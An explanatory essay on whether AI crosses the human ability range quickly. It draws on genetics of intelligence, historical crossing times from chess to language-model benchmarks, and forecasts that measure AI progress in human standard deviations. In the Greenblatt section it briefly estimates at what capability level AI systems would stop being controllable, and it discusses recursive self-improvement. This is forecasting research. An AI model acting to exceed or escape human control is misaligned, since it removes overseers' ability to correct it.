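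Common variants explain more of the variation, but "broken part" is a poor description of something so many people carry, and the simple balance between mutation and selection can't account for it. A single letter of DNA mutates roughly once in 100 million copies per generation. If the new version reduced the number of children by even 1 in 100,000, it would settle at a frequency of only 0.1%. A harmful version that reaches 20% or 30% must have such a small effect on reproduction that chance matters more than selection, or some other process must be keeping it there.

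Rare and common genetic variants may matter at different ends of the IQ range. Malawsky and colleagues followed 6,495 British children and scored each one for rare variants that disable genes. At age 4, the link between this score and lower IQ was 3.9 times as strong near the bottom of the IQ distribution as near the top. By age 16, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. The link between IQ and common variants associated with education grew stronger with age, mainly in the upper half of the distribution. Grace's analogy of the broken fuel tank may therefore fit very low scores in young children better than very high scores in adults.

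The rest of the variation comes from upbringing, schooling, illness, chance and measurement error, along with any genetic effects that these methods miss. People still argue about the proportions. After Wainschtein and colleagues published their results, Alexander wrote in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* that both sides thought the study had resolved the debate over heritability but disagreed on what the resolution was. Twin studies cited by Malawsky and colleagues put the heritability of adult cognitive ability at about 60%, well above the estimates from genomes.

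Grace's conclusion holds whether genes account for 33% or 60% of the variance in test scores. It would be very generous to the narrow-band argument to assume that all the genetic differences in ability would vanish in a world where better brains were hard to design. Even then, the SD of test scores would fall from 15 to 12.3 if the 33% figure is right, or to 9.5 if the 60% figure is. Some of the remaining variation would be measurement error, but people would still differ a great deal because of how they grew up and what they had practised.

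### When the spread could be evidence

Grace allowed one exception, a link between the harm from one mutation and the difficulty of design. If intelligence is easy to improve, small changes to a brain may have large effects, both good and bad. Whether this would widen the spread in ability depends on how selection works.

| How selection acts on a mutation | Genetic variance | Effect of doubling a |
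|---|---|---|
| Cost proportional to effect (s = ka) | Ua/k | Doubles |
| Cost proportional to squared effect (s = ca²) | U/c | None |
| No selection, only chance | 2NUa² | Quadruples |

Here c is a constant like k, and N is the effective size of the population, a measure of how strongly chance affects the frequencies of genes. Biologists expect the squared rule when selection favours people near the middle of a trait's range. *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation* gives an equivalent formula, in which the variance depends on the number of genes, the mutation rate and the strength of selection. The damage per mutation does not affect the variance, because more damaging mutations become rarer in exact proportion to the extra variance each would add. In such a population, Grace's exception would not change the spread even if harm did increase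 with design difficulty.

The number of harmful mutations per birth, U, could also support the opposite conclusion. A brain that is harder to design may have more parts that can break, which would mean more harmful mutations per birth and a wider spread in ability. On this view, wide variation among people is evidence that progress is hard. IQ scores cannot show whether the spread is wide or narrow, because their standard deviation is set at 15 by convention.

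Biologists also have doubts about these models. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* (2026) explains that the standard versions can combine high heritability with strong selection only if mutations at a huge number of sites affect each trait. In fruit flies, at least 1% of the main gene-bearing part of the genome would have to contribute to every trait. One way to avoid this requirement is for the most favoured value of a trait to keep changing. The alternatives to simple balance therefore concern environments, population sizes and side effects of genes, and none of them requires an assumption about how much work it would take to build a better mind.

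Genetic findings so far make a wide spread in human ability look likely whether AI progress is easy or hard. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the spread should hardly change anyone's estimate of how hard progress is.

The common variants still give the narrow-band argument some support. Their effects roughly add up, so a person with the better version of many more of them might be much smarter than anyone alive, without any new kind of brain part. This suggests that many small improvements exist close to the human design. An engineer with an editable working brain and a list of helpful edits might make fast progress. AI developers have neither, and they cannot learn how to improve an artificial network from a list of useful edits to human DNA.

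### Alexander's rival explanations

Alexander usually liked explanations based on harmful mutations, but he thought this one didn't explain why computers took decades to get from the worst human chess players to the best. Mutations may account for the differences among people, but in his view the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. This is a fair objection to mutation as an explanation of AI's history. It weakens Grace's original point less, because she claimed only that the similarity of human brains is no reason to expect AI to cross the range of human ability quickly.

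One of Alexander's alternative explanations was that human brains are powerful machines built for other jobs. He imagined a child with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations per second. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while a grandmaster or a calculating prodigy has found a way to use more of the machine. People with nearly the same hardware would then differ enormously at chess, and a weak player's results would be poor evidence of what a brain can do.

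Alexander's own counterexample was driving. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. If so, the human range is wide even on tasks that suit the brain, where we would expect it to be narrow. Driving should be such a task, because it involves recognising objects and steering around them, and the brain evolved for moving through the world.

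Another possibility was that machines don't spend much time at a human level in any particular skill. A self-driving car might have far better reflexes than a person but cope far worse with ice or with animals on the road, so that its overall performance lands in the human range. Alexander thought this was true but incomplete, and found it surprising that the average landed there so often. A reader of his post gave a good answer, which was that we hold contests between people and computers only where both have a chance. We don't hold them in compiling spreadsheets, where computers would easily win, or in charming voters, where people would. If that is right, the coincidence is partly a selection effect, a distortion caused by how the cases we see were filtered.

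Alexander favored the explanation that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large by comparison. He made up a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Mutations could then make people much worse than Einstein and still leave them far above any chimpanzee. An AI that gained 4 points a year would match a chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50.

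Alexander looked for a real measure of this kind and tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans three times as high as chimpanzees, so the first gap is larger as a ratio, but the second is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander did not know which comparison to use, and he could not have worked it out from the scores. The invented scale has the same weakness, because taking logarithms would shrink the human range relative to the distance below it. Whether AI gains a steady number of points a year is a separate question on either scale.

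He also saw that a wide human range could support opposite forecasts. If AI improved at a steady pace, it would take a long time to cross the range. But if evolution produced such a large range so quickly, intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. In 2017 he thought AI was not like this, because improving a chess engine or self-driving car took a lot of work. Developers have since improved language models a great deal by adding data and computing power, which is more like adding hydrogen, though it has been very expensive.

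### Learning and competence

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, a post by Matthew Barnett, responds to Grace and Alexander, arguing that they had confused what people can do with how well they can learn. A blindfolded Magnus Carlsen would beat Barnett at chess, but Carlsen had practised for hours a day since he was five and Barnett had hardly practised at all. It would be fairer to compare Carlsen with players who had practised as much. Barnett expected people with equal background and motivation to learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. He attributed the remaining differences to broken parts. If you break a different random part in each of 100 identical machines, some will stop, some will slow down and some will carry on as before.

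This usefully corrects the evidence on performance. A beginner and a champion may be the same sort of learner at different stages, in which case the gap between them is mostly a gap in training. But the correction doesn't repair the narrow-band argument, because an AI has to be trained too. Barnett noted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, needed about 100 million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. AlphaGo needed about 2,000 times as many games, so the amount of practice a person needs is a poor guide to how much a machine will need.

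Barnett's claim about the top of the range is harder to test. He expected people with no harmful mutations or cognitive deficits to have extremely similar learning ability, but accepted that hardly any such people exist. The invented population above would have none, since even its most able people carry about 900 harmful mutations.

### What the ablest people show

Differences in ability between humans are much better evidence about what is possible than about how hard it will be to achieve. In the first session of her reading group, Grace asked how much smarter than a human something could be, and how much smarter if it used no more energy than a human. One member suggested comparing average people with the most brilliant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that he was generally hesitant to use differences between humans as evidence about the difficulty of AI progress, but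 thought the comparison fair here because the question was about what could exist, not what anyone would soon achieve. He called the extreme tail of human intelligence "a lower bound for what is possible in the long run".

The brains of the most able people are physical systems that run on about 20 watts, so some arrangement of matter can do whatever they can do on the same power. This argument does not depend on whether their ability comes from better genes, fewer mutations or more practice.

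The highest ability recorded in humans is only a lower bound on what is possible, because it depends on how many people have lived. If ability is normally distributed, about 1 person in 30,000 is more than four SDs above average, 1 in 3.5 million is more than five above, and 1 in a billion is more than six above. A population a thousand times as large as today's would raise the expected record by only about one SD. The most able person alive is the best of some eight billion people who share one basic design, and there is no reason for the limits of intelligence to lie just above that person's level. Christiano expected the gap between the smartest machines and the smartest humans to eventually become much larger than the gap between the smartest human and the average one.

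Attempts to say how much higher the limit is need stronger assumptions. Another member of the reading group estimated that a computer working at the thermodynamic limit could do about 65 million times as many operations as a brain on the same power, but added that this estimate was about computing power, not intelligence. Alexander mentioned a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken as far as it can go, could produce people a hundred SDs above average. The invented population also gives an extreme result, since removing all 1,000 harmful mutations from an average person would add 500 points, or about 32 SDs, if their effects kept adding up. Nobody has measured whether they would, because everyone we can test carries roughly the usual number.

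## Times taken by machines to cross the human range

The narrow-band argument predicts that machines will cross the human range quickly, which we can check against history. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander concluded from the early record that computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to genius level "in field after field". AI Impacts had collected much of that record and later studied six tasks individually.

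| Task | Machine at the start | Machine at the end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Has a beginner's rating (1957) | Has a higher rating than any human (2006) | 49 |
| Go | Plays better than beginners (by 1987) | Beats the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beats novices (about 1956) | Draws with the world champion (1994) | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beats new players (1998) | Beats a strong professional (2018) | About 21 |
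| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below specialists (1996) | Level with specialists (2016) | "About ten" |
| ImageNet | Beats untrained people (2012) | Beats a trained person (2015) | 3 |

### Where each crossing began and ended

Chess has the best record, since people and programs both have Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 800 as a beginner's rating. A graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts a program at about that level in 1957, though AI Impacts could not find his source. The program Rybka reached 2902, a rating no human has matched, in 2006, 49 years later. An earlier AI Impacts estimate of roughly forty years covered only the climb from 1300 to 2800, and it relied on a graph that was apparently drawn before 1993 and ended in a projection. Counting only to Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry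 Kasparov would also give forty years, but one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the strength of early programs, which had no ratings because they rarely entered human tournaments. The evidence is firmer for the top of the human range. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and that October a new version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Under the Elo model, the October version would be the favourite against Ke Jie if the May version could beat him in more than 11% of games.

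Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his draughts program on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats the reported 15-point rise in IBM's share price as weak evidence that the program played at beginner level or better. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook never beat him.

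Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relied on private conversations with programmers for the claim that bots could beat new players of this war game from its release in 1998. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0, though he ranked only about 13th in that year's championship circuit. That match was also played in StarCraft II, a sequel, while the 1998 date is for the original game.

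The figure for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the retina, covers only part of the human range. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson compared programs with 14 eye specialists, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of people without the disease. The earliest program, from 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it was already just below expert level, and the study includes no beginners. In 2016 a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson gives the time as about ten years, although these two programs are twenty years apart.

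ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task with no time limit, and their median error rate of 19% became the beginner level. The expert level was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators. A program with an error rate of 15.3% passed the beginner level in 2012, and one with 4.5% passed the expert level three years later, in 2015.

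*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by these studies, uses the same 5.1% as the error rate of an average human. It puts a beginner at about twice that rate and superhuman performance at half of it, so by its measure machines crossed the human range between 2013 and 2017. The two sources therefore classify the same annotator differently, one as an expert and the other as an average person. The project also covers limit poker, where programs took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. It gives no date for beginner level because researchers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

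### Crossings from 2023 to 2026

Language models have crossed the upper part of the human range much faster. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When it came out in late 2023, experts in the relevant subject scored 65% and the best model scored 39%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, the usual expert baseline is 81.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024, and the best score reached 93% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

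Progress in competition mathematics was just as quick. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems computed for days. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Only seven of that year's 666 human contestants got full marks (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026).

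It is less clear when models crossed the human range in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real faults in open-source software, Stanford HAI found that the best model went from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models had memorised some of the material. Given only the description of a fault, models found the right file far more often in the benchmark's own software than in other software. In the 2025 edition of the AI Index, the best agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

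Margondai and colleagues conclude that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years. The 49 years for chess cover a wider range, from beginner to champion. Olympiad contestants are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, and even the 39% that a model scored on GPQA in 2023 was well above the 22% that highly skilled people from other fields managed on the Diamond questions. A fairer comparison is with the last 700 Elo points in chess, from professional level at about 2200 to Rybka's 2902. At the average pace of the whole crossing, these would take about 16 years, still much longer than the recent crossings took.

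### Groups of people on the Epoch scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to measure the whole range at once. The lab gathered published human scores on AI benchmarks, sorted the people into groups, and entered each group into the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index as if it were another model. It then fitted a straight line to the capabilities of the top three models at each date and used it to estimate when models reached each group's level.

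| Group | Capability | Human scores behind it | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | None given |
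| Top performers | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH level 5 90% | October 2027 (forecast) |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the lab's data, at 2.81. On this scale, experts are exactly halfway between average people and top performers, and the models took 29 months to go from the average level to the expert level.

The human scores in the table rest on little data. The 40% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, came from one doctoral student in computer science, and the 90% from one person with three Olympiad gold medals. The experts' score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is an estimate by the benchmark's makers. The position of the top performers is especially uncertain because it rests on two scores of 90%. In the Epoch equation, a score of 90% places a test-taker 2.2/α above the benchmark's difficulty, where α is the benchmark's slope. That is 2.2 points if the slope is 1 and 1.1 points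 if it is 2, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at the models' recent pace. The lab's 95% interval for the forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, does not include uncertainty about the top performers' position.

The forecast date was too late for mathematics, where RedNote's model equalled the best Olympiad contestants in July 2026. Models can pass the best school-age mathematicians well before they pass the best GeoBench player at recognising places, and a single date for "top performers" hides this difference.

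The lab also removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks from the main analysis: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. It judged them easy for people but hard for AI, which violates the assumption that a single difficulty scale fits both. With these benchmarks included, average people ranked above the experts, because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which they did well and the models did badly, while the skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests.

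The lab tried to fix the full version by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, but average people still seemed too capable because they had not taken the hard tests. Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable for a scale of technical skill, but it also removes tasks on which people kept their lead longest, so the crossing dates apply to technical and scientific questions, as the lab acknowledges. One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that it claimed only that models had matched these groups' accuracy on closed-ended tests.

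### Difficulty and spending

A crossing time is the width of the human range divided by the speed of progress. In chess the range was about 2,100 Elo points wide and programs gained about 43 points a year, which gives 49 years. In the small model from the first section, yearly progress is inputs divided by difficulty, R/d, so crossing a range of width W takes

T = W × d/R

years if inputs and the difficulty per point stay constant.

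Suppose the human range is 60 points wide and each point takes 5 units of input, so crossing the range takes 300 units. A field that spends 10 units a year needs 30 years, and a field that spends 100 needs 3. The crossing time falls by 90% even though the difficulty is the same. The effect of spending is smaller if researchers get in each other's way. If progress grows only with the square root of spending, ten times the money shortens the crossing from 30 years to about 9.5.

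Growing budgets also make later crossings look easier. If spending starts at 10 units and doubles every year, the crossing takes just under five years. If the machine enters the human range five years later, when the budget has reached 320, the same crossing takes about 11 months.

Inputs changed enormously over the period of these studies. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the top program of 1984 as running at 4 MHz and the program that passed human level by 2005 as running at 1,200 MHz, which is 300 times the clock speed. Chess programmers got this increase without paying to develop the chips. More recently, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Over the two years it grew about 15-fold. Todd notes that revenue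 growth brings in more money for computing power, though revenue is not the same as research spending.

Machines took 3 years to cross the human range on ImageNet and 49 years in chess, and some crossings since 2023 have also been quick. These differences could arise even if the work were equally hard, because later projects had far more computing power and money. The crossing times therefore don't show that recognising photographs is 16 times easier than playing chess, or that AI progress has become easier, though both are possible.

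### Which crossings get recorded

The tasks in these studies are not a random sample of what people do. AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its early examples were board games and that it had not looked properly into arithmetic, where one would expect computers to have crossed the whole human range very quickly. On other tasks, machines have yet to catch up with ordinary people. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, so no crossing time can be recorded for these yet.

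A list of completed crossings exaggerates how much faster recent crossings are, because it omits those still under way. If machines entered the human range on a task in 2020, any crossing completed by 2026 took six years or less. Crossings that began in the 1950s have had time to take half a century, so recent ones would look faster on average even if nothing had changed. Part of the speed-up is real, since models passed the experts on GPQA within about a year.

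Benchmarks add another selection effect, because people build them for work that is easy to specify and grade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares using benchmarks to anticipate automation with searching under the streetlight.

The human scores can also be misleading. On GPQA Diamond, experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%, well below the usual baseline of 81.2%, so a model could pass one group of experts long before the other. Margondai and colleagues describe a medical study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues.

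Even with a good baseline, an overall score can hide very uneven abilities. On ImageNet, people tended to confuse dog breeds, while a program that beat them made mistakes on images that required understanding the context. In March 2026 the best model read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, compared with 90% for people, although models had passed the experts on GPQA long before. Averaging such abilities can produce a crossing time that describes none of them. Suppose a test has two halves, and people score between 40% and 80% on each. A program stays at 60% on one half and gains 4 points a year on the other. Its average score takes 20 years to rise from 40% to 80%, but the program crosses the human range in ten years on the half where it improves and never crosses it on the other half.

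### What past crossings can tell a forecaster

Chess programs took decades to cross the human range, so machines do not always cross it almost at once. The evidence for this does not depend on Moravec's unsourced graph. The program that led the Swedish rating list in 1984 was rated 1631, a little above the 1500 of an average player, and it took another 21 years for a program to pass the best humans. Programs then kept improving at about the same pace, gaining roughly 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, which fits Bostrom's image of a train that does not slow down at Humanville.

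A defender of the narrow-band argument could say that it concerned general intelligence and that chess is a narrow skill. AI Impacts allowed that general intelligence might behave differently, for instance because training may matter less. The models on the Epoch scale are much more general than a chess program, and they took more than two years to go from the level of average people to that of domain experts on technical tests. That is fast, but much longer than the single day in Alexander's imaginary timeline.

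The cases here also give rough bounds on the pace under past conditions. The fastest rise from the level of ordinary people to that of trained experts took machines between two and three years, and the slowest full crossing took about half a century. Someone who expects inputs to keep growing as they have since 2023 should give much more weight to the recent cases than to draughts. We could infer difficulty from these bounds only if we also knew the inputs each crossing took.

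These crossing times would be a poor guide if AI systems began to speed up their own development. AI Impacts made this point about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or builds a better successor. Suppose the 60-point range again takes 5 units of input per point, but research effort starts at 10 units a year and doubles with every 10 points of capability because the AI does more of the work. The first 10 points take five years. A forecaster who extrapolated this pace would expect the other 50 to take 25 years, but they take less than five, and the last 10 take about eight weeks.

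This reply depends on how much AI contributes to research and how that contribution grows with capability. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested agents on six machine-learning tasks in 72 set-ups. The agents designed methods that matched or beat the best human method in 10 of the set-ups, 8 of which were on a single task. But AI doesn't have to match the best human researchers to speed up their work, so acceleration could begin while machines are still within the human range, or even below it.

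AI Impacts thought that comparing the time taken to cross the human range with the time spent below it should still be informative in such a future. That is doubtful if effort grows over time. In the example above, the two halves of the range are equally difficult, yet the lower half takes almost nine years and the upper half about 13 months.

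## Human standard deviations as a measure of machine progress

Once an AI system is better than the best person in a field, human scores no longer measure how good it is, so some forecasters extend the human scale. They estimate how many human standard deviations (SDs) of ability machines have gained from a given amount of progress, assume that the rate will hold, and ask what a researcher several SDs better than anyone alive could achieve. Their answers matter most in forecasts of how fast AI would improve if it did its own research.

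Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, works through the method in detail. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, a company that adopts it has ten times as much effective compute on the same chips. Greenblatt's median guess was that an AI company would increase its effective compute tenfold six times in the first year after AI took over all its research.

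He supposed that each tenfold increase would give the company three times as many copies of its AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and make it 1.2 SDs better within a given profession. Six increases would add 7.2 SDs. He expected the AIs to start slightly below the best humans, so they would end about 6 SDs above them. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so these AIs would be about 11 SDs above the median.

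A difference of a couple of SDs would matter a great deal. Greenblatt thought that AIs 4 SDs above the human range might just barely be controllable if their speed and numbers were strictly limited, but that AIs 6 SDs above it and running at full scale probably would not be.

### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's main evidence was a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take. He converted each model's percentile into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, so the average gain was between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase. A forecaster who used only one of these exams could get anything from 0.3 to 1.9 SDs per tenfold increase.

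Later models fit the same rough figure. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 SD better than the one before in competitive programming and on the AIME, a mathematics contest. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much computation as o1. For the step from o1-preview to o1, Greenblatt said only that a tenfold increase was plausible.

The estimate for Go was higher. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rose from an Elo rating of 2400, about the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best human. It gained roughly 1.9 SDs with 2.7 times the computation, or more than 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt lowered his estimate to 2 to 4 SDs because progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast, and because the larger final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings. He thought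 the figure might be closer to 1 if the program could not search ahead while playing.

### Brain size

The highest estimate, 2 to 6 SDs, is based on human brain size. A person whose brain is one SD larger than average has about 12% more brain volume and, on average, an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. About twenty successive 12% increases would make a brain ten times as large, and at 0.3 SDs each they add up to 6 SDs. Greenblatt got 3 instead by assuming that a network ten times as large would also train on ten times as much data, and so use a hundred times as much computation.

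This calculation extrapolates far beyond the human data. The brain sizes of people within 3 SDs of the average differ by a factor of about two at most, and the calculation extends the human trend to a factor of ten.

Measuring progress in human SDs also raises a puzzle, because people's intelligence varies more with brain size than machine-learning scaling laws would suggest. Under these laws, each further improvement in a model requires multiplying the computation. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, 12% more computation should add less than one IQ point, but a 12% larger brain is associated with 4 or 5 more points. A gain of one SD should take about seven times the computation, even though people one SD apart don't have brains that differ sevenfold in size.

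One answer is that brain size partly reflects other things that affect IQ. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and Greenblatt noted that people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and work better. Enlarging a brain without changing anything else would then raise IQ by less than the correlation suggests. A correlation of 0.3 also means that brain size accounts for only about 9% of the variance in IQ, so most of the variation between people comes from something other than scale. Another answer is that brains gain more from extra size than today's networks do. Greenblatt gave more weight to the evidence from machines, but the brain comparison raised his best guess somewhat, and he expected the returns in AI to move towards those in brains as systems became superhuman. That seems to give too much weight to a correlation that could be largely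 due to age and health.

### Ranks and standard deviations

Greenblatt also tried measuring progress by rank. In this version, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20, for example from 2,000th best to 100th best. An AI that was already the best would become as good as the best person on 20 Earths, then on 400, and so on.

The table follows an AI that starts 1.5 SDs above the median, a level that 1 person in 15 reaches. The last two columns give the share of people who would be at least as good as the AI.

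| Tenfold increases | SDs above the median in the SD model | Share of people, SD model | Share of people, rank model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 300 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1 in 5.9 million | 1 in 120,000 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 1 in 6.7 billion | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1 in 31 trillion | 1 in 48 million |

The two models hardly differ after one increase. After two, both put the AI in the top few hundred of a profession of two million. After three, the SD model puts it ahead of everybody, while the rank model leaves about 17 people ahead of it. Their results diverge because each additional SD on a normal curve is rarer by a larger factor than the one before, whereas the rank model uses the same factor every time.

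Greenblatt preferred SDs overall. He suspected that ranks would be more accurate around the level of top humans, because machines have crossed that part of the range more slowly than SDs would predict, but that ranks would predict progress that is too slow above it. In Go, he guessed that the best program anyone could now build would be 3 to 8 tenfold increases past the point where programs began to beat the best human, and he thought it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The rank model predicts that a program would match the best player from 8,000 Earths after three increases, which is far below his estimate, but from 26 billion Earths after eight. Go is therefore clear evidence against the rank model only if there are fewer than seven increases, or if no human from any number of Earths could win, which Greenblatt also thought possible.

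Human data cannot show which of the two curves is correct above the level of the best human. The curves differ by a factor of more than 600,000 after five increases, and all the people we could use to check them are in the first few rows of the table.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses SDs for one skill, research taste, in its AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it, describes taste as a multiplier on computing efficiency, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from less computation.

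The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7 and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Between and beyond these points every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.55, so at z SDs above the median

taste = 3.7^(z/3).

The number of standard deviations (SDs) by which an AI exceeds the human median rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If taste multiplies by 3.7 with every 3 SDs, an AI 9 SDs above the median would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 50.

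The model includes a ceiling on taste. Its curve stays close to the constant factor around the human range and flattens above it, so its figure at 9 SDs is below 50. How far below depends on where the forecasters put the ceiling, and no researcher has come close enough to the ceiling to show where it is.

The support for a constant factor within the human range is a survey of 12 people. For a field of 1,000 researchers, the median answer implied that the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the gain per SD between the median and the top. For a field of 100, the ratio was 0.95. A constant factor predicts a ratio of exactly 1, so the answers fit well. But the range from the 90th percentile to the top is part of the range from the median to the top, which pulls the ratio towards 1 even if the factor isn't constant, and the respondents were giving opinions about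 the kinds of researchers who exist.

Small revisions to the median-to-top factor have much larger effects beyond the human range. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland raised his estimate of the factor from 3.7 to 4, and Brendan Halstead chose 4.35. Without the ceiling, the figure at 9 SDs rises from about 50 to 64 with Lifland's new estimate and to about 82 with Halstead's.

Taste matters so much in the model because it can drive recursive self-improvement. If taste grows faster than the research effort each gain requires, each doubling of research speed arrives sooner than the last, even without better coding or more chips. The model's builders call this a taste-only singularity, and it happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's original settings.

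Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, also assumes that each extra SD of ability speeds up progress by the same factor. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adjusts its estimate of the returns to research to account for AI becoming smarter over time, and puts the chance that software progress would accelerate after its initial boost at about 60%.

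All these forecasts use SDs only as an intermediate unit. If an AI gains 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute and each SD multiplies taste by 1.55, halving the first number and squaring the second would leave the growth in taste unchanged. Forecasters need only the combined rate, but they calculate it from data on machines (SDs per tenfold increase) and data on people (value per SD), and an error in either compounds. With a factor of 1.55, six tenfold increases at 1.2 SDs each would multiply taste by 23. At 4 SDs each, Greenblatt's high figure for Go, they would multiply it by about 35,000 if there were no ceiling.

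### What the data can test

We can combine the two records only if standard deviations measure real differences among people, machines improve along the same dimension, and the return per standard deviation stays constant beyond the best human.

The claim about people is the easiest to check. An SD of IQ is a conventional unit, but a laboratory could give many researchers the same problem and computing budget and compare what the best of them achieve with what the median researcher achieves. Twelve opinions are a poor substitute for a large trial of this kind.

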